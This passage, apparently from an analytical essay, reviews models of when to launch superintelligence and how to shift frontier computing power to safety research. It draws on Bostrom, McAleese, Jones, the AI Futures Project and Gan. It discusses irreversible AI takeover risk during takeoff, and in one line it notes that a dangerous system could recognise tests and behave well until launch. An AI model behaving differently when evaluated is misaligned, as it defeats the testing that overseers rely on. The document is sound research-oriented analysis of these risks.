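The background hazard can also be a person's own chance of dying. If the average person has 40 years left, that is roughly 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, a year. Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. The best wait, in years, is

ln(0.5 × (h + r) / h) / r

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to different rates of safety progress.

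| Launch risk falls by (continuous yearly rate) | Best wait | Risk at launch | Average person's chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 3.2 years | 45% | 50% |
| 5% | 8.1 years | 33% | 54% |
| 8.5% | 9.3 years | 23% | 61% |
| 10% | 9.2 years | 20% | 64% |
| 20% | 7.5 years | 11% | 74% |
| 50% | 4.7 years | 5% | 85% |

If safety research removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 percent to about 51, a proportional gain of 2 percent. That isn't worth it, because 2.5 percent of people die during the year. If research removes 50 percent of the risk each year, waiting is very worthwhile at first, but after five years there is little risk left to remove. The longest worthwhile wait is at a rate of about 8.5 percent, because progress is fast enough to justify waiting but takes many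 years to remove most of the risk.

Speeding up safety research can move the best launch date in either direction. Raising the rate of safety progress from 3 to 5 percent a year lengthens the best wait by almost five years, while raising it from 20 to 50 percent shortens it by almost three. People are better off in both cases. But going from 1 to 2 percent doesn't make them better off in this example, because launching immediately is best at either rate.

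A one-off gain is easier to value. Suppose safety research jumps a year ahead and then continues at 10 percent a year. The risk falls to 20 percent one year earlier, so the launch can come a year earlier at the same risk. This raises the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 63.6 to 65.2 percent. As in the vaccine example, the speed-up is worth one year's benefits.

Finishing the AI system a year sooner is worth nothing here if it would have been ready before the best launch date anyway, because it would only wait longer to be launched. That changes if researchers need the finished system to make it safe.

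### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for existing people only. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since 170,000 people already die every day.

His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. That makes life expectancy 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

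(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x is below 97.1 percent. The 1,400 years depend on medicine that nobody has invented. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent risk threshold applies only to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. A later, safer launch may be better than both. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, then under Bostrom's formula, launching immediately is best only when the risk is below about 19 percent.

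The timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds up the years people can expect to live before and after launch, and finds the launch date that gives the largest total. The table shows some of the paper's waits.

| Yearly cut in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
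| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years* |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*The published table has 14.3 years here, but the paper's own formula gives 31.4.

(The 50 percent row differs from the earlier example mainly because Bostrom's rates are cuts over a full year. Halving the risk every year is a continuous rate of 69 percent.)

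The alarming result in the top row, launching with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, follows from assuming that the launch will never get any safer. With any reasonable rate of progress, the model's wait is several years when the risk starts high, but the risk at launch is still large. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent each year, the launch comes after 9.4 years, with a 19 percent chance that everyone dies.

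Bostrom then changes how he values the years of life. The next table shows the effect when the initial risk is 50 percent.

| How future life counts | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Same discount, life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
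| Same again, with aversion to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting matters most when safety improves slowly. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400-year life expectancy after a successful launch counts as 33 years, and the 40-year life expectancy without a launch counts as 18. Success is then less than twice as good as never launching, instead of 35 times as good. The highest chance of failure at which launching still beats never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, that threshold rises to 72 percent.

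Bostrom models risk aversion using estimates from health economics of how people value longer lives. Under his middle estimate, ten times as much life is worth about 5.5 times as much to a person. This makes it less attractive to gamble the life one already has, so the waits before launch get longer. Risk aversion makes little difference when safety improves quickly. If the risk halves each year, the wait is between three and four years in every version.

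### Waiting after the system exists

So far, safety has improved at the same rate every year. Bostrom expects progress to be uneven, because researchers can do more once they have AGI to study and to help them. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months after that, then fast progress for about a year, and a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent when the system becomes ready. Research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year before that date, 70 percent a year for the next three months, 25 percent a year for the year after that, and 5 percent a year from then on. Bostrom uses these rates in one of his scenarios, but the initial risk and the exact lengths of the periods are invented for this example.

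A month's delay before the system is ready lowers the launch risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, but about 0.2 percent of people die during that month, so the delay does more harm than good. A month's delay immediately after the system is ready lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points, which far outweighs the same number of deaths. The best plan is to pause for fifteen months and launch at a risk of 11 percent, which raises the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80 to 86 percent.

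Building AGI faster can even make sense, to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI would normally arrive in five years, but for at least one level of initial risk the best launch date is 1.3 years away. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should move quickly to AGI and then possibly slow down before fully deploying it.

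This gives capability research a benefit it lacked in the simplest deadline model, but only if someone can hold back a finished system. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of their competitors, much less than the fifteen-month pause in this example. If the developer has to launch immediately, finishing sooner only leaves less time for safety research.

A pause also gives developers time to test a system and use the results to decide when to launch. In Bostrom's testing model, the initial risk could be any of seven equally likely values from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. The probability of failing each test equals the system's risk. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20 percent and one failure raises it to about 80 percent, before counting any improvements to the system. A developer can therefore launch early after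 several passes and wait longer after failures. The tests would be much less useful if a dangerous system could recognise them and behave well until the launch.

Bostrom lists fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it would help. A ban could push the work into secret military projects. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use up its lead on safety work, partly because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

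### Future generations

Bostrom's paper leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. It also sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds have moral status or whether we live in a simulation. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doesn't think this caveat is enough. He calls it a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom present the case for moving fast and then say he was only exploring one moral view. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the consideration of future generations to later work that may never appear. This choice especially surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work, including *Astronomical Waste*, helped persuade people that the far future matters enormously.

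In the online discussion of the paper, several people raised the related objection that existing people also care about what happens after they die. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or don't want humanity to end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He also thought governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. His critics agreed that governments don't give future people equal weight, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

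Even a modest concern for future generations makes the optimal wait before launch much longer. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, this assumption lengthens the optimal wait in Bostrom's basic model from 9.4 years to 19.6 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6 percent.

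The same commenter compared a launch that has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest very long lives. The two are equally good under Bostrom's simple calculation, but most people would find the second horrifying, and the first seems even worse because it will probably leave nobody to continue humanity. Bostrom answered that the calculation is only about life expectancy and doesn't show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress, and that some people object to the second launch's very unequal outcomes.

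Another critic argued that by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. This objection holds up surprisingly well. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a 1 percent chance of raising life expectancy to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves it at 40. The average is 53.6 years, so by the simple calculation, launching is worth up to a 25 percent risk of extinction. With a 3 percent discount rate, the limit falls to 0.8 percent. Anyone who finds the 25 percent absurd therefore has some reason to distrust the undiscounted 97 percent too.

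### Who accepts the risk

A developer or a government would decide whether to launch superintelligence, whereas patients decide whether to have their own operations. Haggstrom thinks whoever decides should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also doubts, without citing a survey, that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying in return for living to 1,000.

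Bostrom discusses how the best launch date differs between people. In the simplified example with a 10 percent rate of progress, it is now for someone with ten years left to live and 12.5 years from now for someone with sixty. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would bring the best date forward. He also warns that what people say they want may not match their interests, for example because they have different beliefs about the risk. But if a person with sixty years left doesn't consent to the risk of an earlier launch, another person's greater need for it doesn't make that risk voluntary.

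The calculation also assumes that everyone benefits from success. Suppose only one person in ten gets a life expectancy of 1,400 years and the others stay at 40. The average is then 176 years and the simple threshold is still 77 percent, even though any risk is too high for the nine people in ten who gain nothing.

Some outcomes may be worse than death. One commenter worried that a small group could align superintelligence to itself and use it to dominate everyone else forever. The model treats a failed launch as a loss of all remaining years, so it can't represent a future in which people would rather be dead. Including such outcomes would favour a longer wait if safety research makes them less likely, but waiting could make them more likely if it mainly helps a small group gain control.

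### Living longer without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is also weaker if people can live longer by other means. A commenter objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence. Others mentioned cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them.

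In the simplified example, halving the death rate would lengthen the best wait from 9.2 years to 15. Bostrom agrees that a lower death rate favors a longer wait. He considers a case where people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting fifty years for a safer launch would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now.

He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, because new treatments need long clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world. In his replies, he said that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, even though current methods might already work. He thought that AI short of superintelligence could speed up longevity research, which would be another reason to pause late.

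The critic was right that Bostrom's main tables leave out falling mortality. He does test separately what happens if it drops to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best pauses get longer, but not dramatically. With a 1.5 percent rate, some become very long. He doesn't say how likely this drop is, so readers can't tell from the tables how much the possibility should change the launch date.

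### When only existential risk counts

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) considers the same choice but counts only existential catastrophes. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing one, and that each year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving the alignment problem would take about fifty years.

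He compares this with the state risk of waiting, which he puts at about 0.003 percent a year using Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar dangers. A year's delay therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. He thinks humanity could wait a thousand years without a significant problem if state risk were the only consideration.

Other dangerous inventions are a stronger reason to hurry, because aligned superintelligence might prevent the harm they would do. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers add up to about 8 percent over a century. Spread evenly, that is around 0.08 percent a year, still far less than the percentage point gained from research. But these are mostly step risks, so the next few years could be much riskier than average if a dangerous technology is about to arrive.

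With McAleese's guesses, the best time to launch in Binder's model depends on whether one counts an individual's survival or humanity's. A year of safety research raises the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent, a proportional gain of 2 percent. That is less than the 2.5 percent of people who die each year, so a person who cares only about living to see success should want to launch now. If only existential catastrophes count, the background hazard is below 0.1 percent a year, and waiting the full fifty years is best because it raises humanity's chance of a good outcome from 50 to about 96 percent. The two answers differ only if safety research is slow, and McAleese calls his estimate of its pace very uncertain. If each year of research removed 2.5 percentage points of risk instead of one, waiting twenty years, until the risk was gone, would be best in both cases.

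McAleese doesn't always recommend delay. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while developers wait, more groups will be able to build superintelligence, including some with no safety team. He prefers differential technological development, because humanity would be less exposed to other dangerous technologies during an AI delay if they were delayed too.

### When the danger lasts as long as the AI runs

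Binder, Bostrom and McAleese all treat superintelligence mainly as a step risk, which waiting can reduce. In Jones's 2024 model, AI is instead a state risk. As Bostrom summarises the model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs, and a planner has to decide how long to run it.

In a simplified example, suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as 10 percent more consumption is worth more than a 1 percent cut in the chance of being alive. That holds until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If it is worth six times today, another year of AI is worth the risk.

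If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and the ratio reaches ten when people are 55 times richer. That takes forty years, and by then the total chance of extinction is 33 percent. If a dollar is instead worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the ratio reaches ten after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. Bostrom reports that the best running time in Jones's model is also highly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

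Jones found that people should accept much more total extinction risk if AI also reduces ordinary deaths. Longer life loses value more slowly than extra consumption, and lower mortality directly offsets the risk of extinction. For example, if running AI cut yearly mortality from 2.5 to 1.5 percent, that would cancel a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction for someone who cared only about their own survival.

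Waiting has no safety benefit in a model where the yearly risk never changes. In Houlden's later extensions, pauses and investment can make AI safer, so safety research has value there too. If research cut the yearly risk in the logarithmic example from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, AI would be worth running until a year of life was worth 12.5 times a year's consumption. That would take 65 years, and the total risk of human extinction would rise from 33 to 41 percent because people would run the safer AI for longer to get more growth. They would still be better off by the model's standard.

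## Frontier computing power: moving it from capability research or customers to safety

The models of launch timing take the pace of safety research as given. A developer can raise that pace by giving safety researchers more computing power, but it has to take it from something else. Customers get less service if it comes from them, and better AI arrives later if it comes from capability research.

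### The proposals of summer 2026

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a letter to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, according to IFP. Pacing means deliberately moderating when developers build AI systems above a given capability level. The letter didn't include a method for doing this. In August the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, set out four options for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group had spent most of a week on them and called them tentative.

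| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause improvements to frontier models | All computing power serves customers |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety research |
| Limit the AI that companies use for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago |
| Limit the risk | Each company incurs less than a 1 percent existential risk per month |

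A government could impose the pause with little preparation, and the AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap. The project considers the risk limit the best option if it is done well, because companies would then gain from anything that makes their AI safer, such as using less efficient but safer algorithms. But the limit would depend on outside assessors' judgment. Companies would press the assessors to find less risk, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

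How long American companies can slow down depends partly on China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan's (2026) summary in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Amodei argued that slowing capability gains could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing.

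IFP is more cautious about pacing because it finds the evidence on the risks weak and the benefits of more advanced AI potentially large. It would start only if automated AI research passed a threshold that careful analysis had linked to severe risk. Companies would then move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to customers, new applications or safety. IFP adds that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

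### An example with a 75 percent risk

In an example the AI Futures Project uses to illustrate its risk limit, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Takeoff is the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work. Racing through it carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation could cut to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

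The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and doesn't base any of them on data. It says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

A 40 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51, since 1 − e^(−0.51) is 0.4. Spread evenly across three companies and 18 months, that is about 0.9 percent per company per month, close to the proposed limit of 1 percent. If regulation stretched the takeoff period to 30 months, the average would have to be below 0.6 percent to keep the total risk at 40 percent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1 percent is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate.

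### A stock of safety knowledge

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that initially gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The developer's total computing power doubles every six months. By the end of the takeoff period, AI also does research ten times as fast with the same computing power.

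Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger of every later model. The hazard in a given month is

(h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

where h is the state risk of having a model that capable in use and k is the step risk of making models more capable. Each time S grows by 0.69, the hazard halves. At full speed, state and step risk each make up half of the total.

Gan calculates that a month of safety research with 5 percent of computing power adds 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The calculation assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project applied the 40 percent to a system of regulation, not a pause, so the result depends on Gan's interpretation as well as the original guess.

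Under Gan's formula, a one-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent. That is roughly a hundred times the reduction from a month in the main deadline example, which was 0.031 percentage points. The assumed danger is much larger here, and every month of safety research reduces it. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the pause lowers it to about 23 percent.

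Extra computing power helps much less than extra time. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers also learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety research. Tripling that share from 5 to 15 percent would make learning 37 percent faster, and raising it to 100 percent would make learning only 2.7 times as fast.

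### Taking from customers or from capability research

In the main case, Gan caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If customers give up computing power at a constant rate, this cap allows safety's share to rise from 5 percent to about 15, while customers' share falls from 45 to 35. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 58 percent, and no new capability is delayed.

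Taking computing power from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period. In Gan's model, halving the research share reduces the pace to about 71 percent at any given level of capability and total computing power. If capability research gets a constant x percent of computing power, the takeoff period lasts

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)) months.

With x at 50 percent, that is 18 months. With x at 25 percent, it is only 22 months, because total computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

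The delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. On balance, taking one percentage point of computing power from capability research cuts the hazard 25 percent more than taking it from customers.

Slowing capability research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will no longer need after the takeoff period. If customers could use all of that computing power, their share would rise from 45 to 95 percent, and they would lose a lot with each month of delay. They would lose much less if data centres built for training turned out to be unsuitable for serving customers, because their share would then stay at 45 percent.

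The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point to safety when safety already has about 15 percent. Service losses are in Gan's index units, and the whole allowance is 3.6 units.

| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research, if customers can use what it frees later | Taken from capability research, if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services lost | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
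| Cut in total hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Cut per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

The two sources are equally good if customers can use 63.5 percent of computing power after the takeoff period, because taking from capability research then loses 25 percent more in services and removes 25 percent more hazard. It is better to take from customers if they can use more than that, and from capability research if they can use less.

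### Doing safety work early

The same sacrifice by customers improves safety more if most of it comes early. Among schedules that leave capability research unchanged, the best one Gan found starts by giving safety more than a third of all computing power. It then lowers safety's share in steps, back to 5 percent by halfway through the rise in capability. This schedule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, while a constant share for safety reduces it to 58 percent.

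Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger, because three-quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only the last three months. Giving up one percent of total computing power also takes much less value from customers at the start than at the end, because the total grows eightfold over the 18 months and the models improve.

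If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the same schedule lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases the schedule removes about 49 percent of the total hazard. A risk of 10 percent, the higher of the two medians from surveys of AI researchers, would fall to 5.3 percent.

At this level of sacrifice, slowing capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. Slowing it helps more when customers have already given up a lot. If they can lose 69 percent of their takeoff-period services, schedules that don't slow capability research lower the risk only to 30 percent. Slowing it too lowers the risk to 21 percent if customers can use the freed computing power later, and to 14.5 percent if they can't.

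The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff period, when more capable AI could help with alignment and governance. Gan's main case excludes this benefit, because a month of safety research is equally productive throughout. A pause that starts after about month 16 then does more harm than good, since the model in use is already dangerous and little of the hazard lies ahead. (This is close to Binder's condition for when to stop waiting.)

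In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan tests other assumptions with a 12-month pause that moves all of capability research's computing power to safety. In the main case, pausing immediately is best and lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period. But if half of early safety knowledge also stops being useful for the strongest models, pausing after about nine months is best and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately.

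So AI Futures' argument works in Gan's model only if early lessons also become outdated, or if AI makes safety research much more than three times as productive, as in Bostrom's argument for pausing late.

### What changes the 63.5 percent threshold

Whether to take computing power from customers or capability research depends on several inputs that nobody knows well. The table shows Gan's threshold when one of them changes.

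| Change to the main case | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.5% | Depends on what customers can use later |
| Capability research starts with 65 percent of computing power | 97% | Capability research |
| It starts with 35 percent | 47% | Customers |
| Capability research responds less to computing power (exponent 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98% | Capability research |
| It responds in proportion (exponent 1) | 41% | Customers |
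| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power | 116% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38% | Customers |
| Extra service loses value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 240% | Capability research |
| Customers can lose 34.5 percent of services | 107% | Capability research |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months | 61% | Depends on what customers can use later |

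If the threshold is above 100 percent, taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much of it customers can use. The level of danger doesn't affect the threshold. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, taking computing power from either source removes proportionally less hazard, so their ranking stays the same.

Real companies may be far from the main case. Anthropic's financial filings imply that at most 38 percent of its spending on computing power went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere in that half-year. In Gan's model, once capability research has more than 64 percent of computing power, taking some from it always sacrifices less than taking it from customers, because losing one percentage point then slows the research less.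 He concludes that a company like this should slow capability research instead of giving customers less.

The 73 percent also includes free users, other internal uses and some safety research, so the share for capability research could be below 64 percent. Estimates for OpenAI are about three-quarters in 2024, which is above 64 percent, and half in 2025, which is below it.

### Limiting both risk and delay

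A government might want to promise both that the monthly risk will stay below some limit and that new capabilities will arrive no more than a year late. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that the government can't guarantee both unless it knows that safety research is at least somewhat productive. Otherwise, safety research might be so unproductive that a year of extra work would still leave the final model above the limit.

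Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan notes Amodei's argument that safety research achieves far more with current models than it used to, but says this gives a regulator no number to rely on, so he treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. He scales it so that 1 is the value he fitted to the 40 percent judgment, and at 0.5 safety research adds knowledge half as fast.

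His limit on the hazard is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Four steps give the lowest productivity that could satisfy both promises.

1. Without any safety knowledge, having the final model in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard can exceed 1. At a constant 2.82 a month, catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average.)
2. This is about 57 times the limit. The stock of safety knowledge must therefore reach ln(57) = 4.05, enough to halve the hazard 5.8 times.
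3. With all computing power and a productivity of 1, safety research adds at most 0.236 a month. Reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The takeoff period can last at most 30 months: 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. The lowest possible productivity is 17.2 / 30 = 0.57.

No rules can guarantee both promises unless the government can rule out a productivity below 0.57. Allowing two years of delay, the upper end of Amodei's range, lowers that threshold to 0.41. Halving the risk limit raises it to 0.67. If productivity might be close to zero, no delay is long enough.

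The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that safety research gets all the computing power for the whole 30 months, with none left for building the final model. So a productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough.

### Learning first and developing later

Gan's policy for meeting both promises begins with a year in which all computing power goes to safety research and capability doesn't advance. The developer's computing power quadruples during that year, so 12.5 percent of the new total equals half of the old one. That is enough to develop AI at the original full-speed pace. The other 87.5 percent stays with safety research until the final model is ready at month 30.

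This works if productivity is at least 0.69. The threshold is higher than 0.57 because capability research takes an eighth of the computing power during development, and because resuming development brings back step risk, which doubles the hazard at the end.

The policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if productivity is 0.69 and a 2 percent chance if it is 1. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years.

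Better evidence about productivity would make the promises less demanding. If the government could rule out productivity below 1, the least demanding version of the policy would need only 7.5 months of learning. After that, 21 percent of computing power would go to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of their services over five years, though they would still lose about half over the first two. If productivity is exactly 1, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent, because this version does no more safety research than the limit requires.

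The policy depends on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it stops being useful as models become more capable, a year of learning is enough only if productivity is above 1.

A monthly limit on the hazard can also leave the total risk high. If the hazard stayed at 4.92 percent for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's policy does much better because the hazard stays far below the limit for most of the period. A limit on the total hazard would control the overall risk directly, but it would be equally hard to guarantee by a deadline.

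### Fixed shares of computing power

If each use gets a fixed share of computing power, the productivity of safety research affects the risk but not the dates when new capabilities arrive. Under a risk limit, the delay depends on that productivity instead. In Gan's simulations, a limit that causes 12 months of delay at a productivity of 1 causes 25 months at 0.5 and 52 months at 0.25.

Fixed shares of computing power can increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing. Gan tested minimum shares that leave 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research and lengthen the takeoff period by exactly a year. With no safety progress, these shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. Requiring companies to use older models for AI research, with a lag of 21 months, raises it by 16.8 points, because most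 of the extra time comes late in the takeoff.

A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even when safety research achieves nothing. The first model is not very dangerous, and the developer has more computing power when it resumes, so it spends less time with the later models. This result assumes that a faster pace adds no step risk. If hurrying makes each advance more dangerous, the pause could raise the overall risk.

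### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's results show what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply when combined with his own assumptions, and he doesn't present them as forecasts. The fall in risk from 75 to 51 percent depends heavily on his assumption that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40 percent. If the pause would lower it only to 50 percent, safety research is less productive, and the same kind of schedule leaves a 58 percent risk. If the pause would lower it to 30 percent, the schedule leaves a 43 percent risk.

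Neither assumption changes the 63.5 percent threshold by more than two percentage points, so guesses about danger affect the comparison between customers and capability research much less than they affect the risk figures. The comparison still depends heavily on how one values customers' services and on how much computing power capability research already has.

The main results also assume that danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because AI that is still under control helps align its successors. In the one case Gan tries where the danger continues, a constant-share rule that meets the 11.5 percent limit on lost services leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

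Both papers are preprints by one author. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and says he checked all of its output. The best schedules he found may not be the best possible, because he searched only schedules that change shares at a few set points. His models cover a single developer that follows the rules, and they represent rivals only through the deadline.

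### Telling safety research from capability research

Requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research achieves little if they can relabel capability research as safety. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell the two apart, because companies know more about their own work and most research will probably be a mixture. The project would instead require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the computing power they count as safety research. A company that used that computing power for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

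If safety research is published, a company may leave its best methods out of the experiments to keep them secret, and the results would then apply less well to its real systems. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with about 5 percent of computing power, so that little is lost if companies misuse all of it, and raising the share to 25 percent once the rules work.

Auditors would also need better records than companies keep now. Anthropic states in its filings that it plans its computing power as a whole, not by individual workload, and its estimate of safety's share relies on labels from a single week. A voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026 provides for internal controls and independent auditors, but Gan points out that it does not set an amount of computing power for safety research.

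Even honest safety research can speed up capability, as the dispute over RLHF showed. Gan compared 13 versions of how safety research might work, for a regulator who has to set the shares of computing power before knowing which version is true. In the ten versions without this spillover into capability, not knowing raises risk by at most 0.28 percentage points. With spillover, it can raise risk by 5.9 points under the 11.5 percent limit on lost services if customers can use the freed computing power later. Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, so the regulator could have moved more computing power to safety without exceeding the limit.

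In one of its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that using 25 percent of computing power for safety research helps capability as much as another 5 percent for capability research would. If customers get 70 percent and capability research gets the remaining 5, this spillover doubles the effective share for capability to 10 percent. By Gan's formula, the takeoff period would last about 33 months without the spillover and 28 with it. The spillover therefore shortens the delay from 15 months to 10. Without it, the delay would be three months longer than the year China is expected to need to catch up.

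## Competing developers: what safety progress is worth in a race

Gan's single-developer model represents rivals only as a deadline. In a race, each developer also reacts to what the others do. A catastrophe at one developer harms all of them, while most of the prize may go to whoever finishes first. A developer that finds a safer method can use it to go faster rather than to reduce risk.

### Cutting safety to finish first

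*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, which is assumed to be powerful enough to transform the world. Teams can finish sooner by skimping on precautions. The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own precautions. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other.

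A simplified race with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. A team gains only if it finishes first and avoids a disaster.

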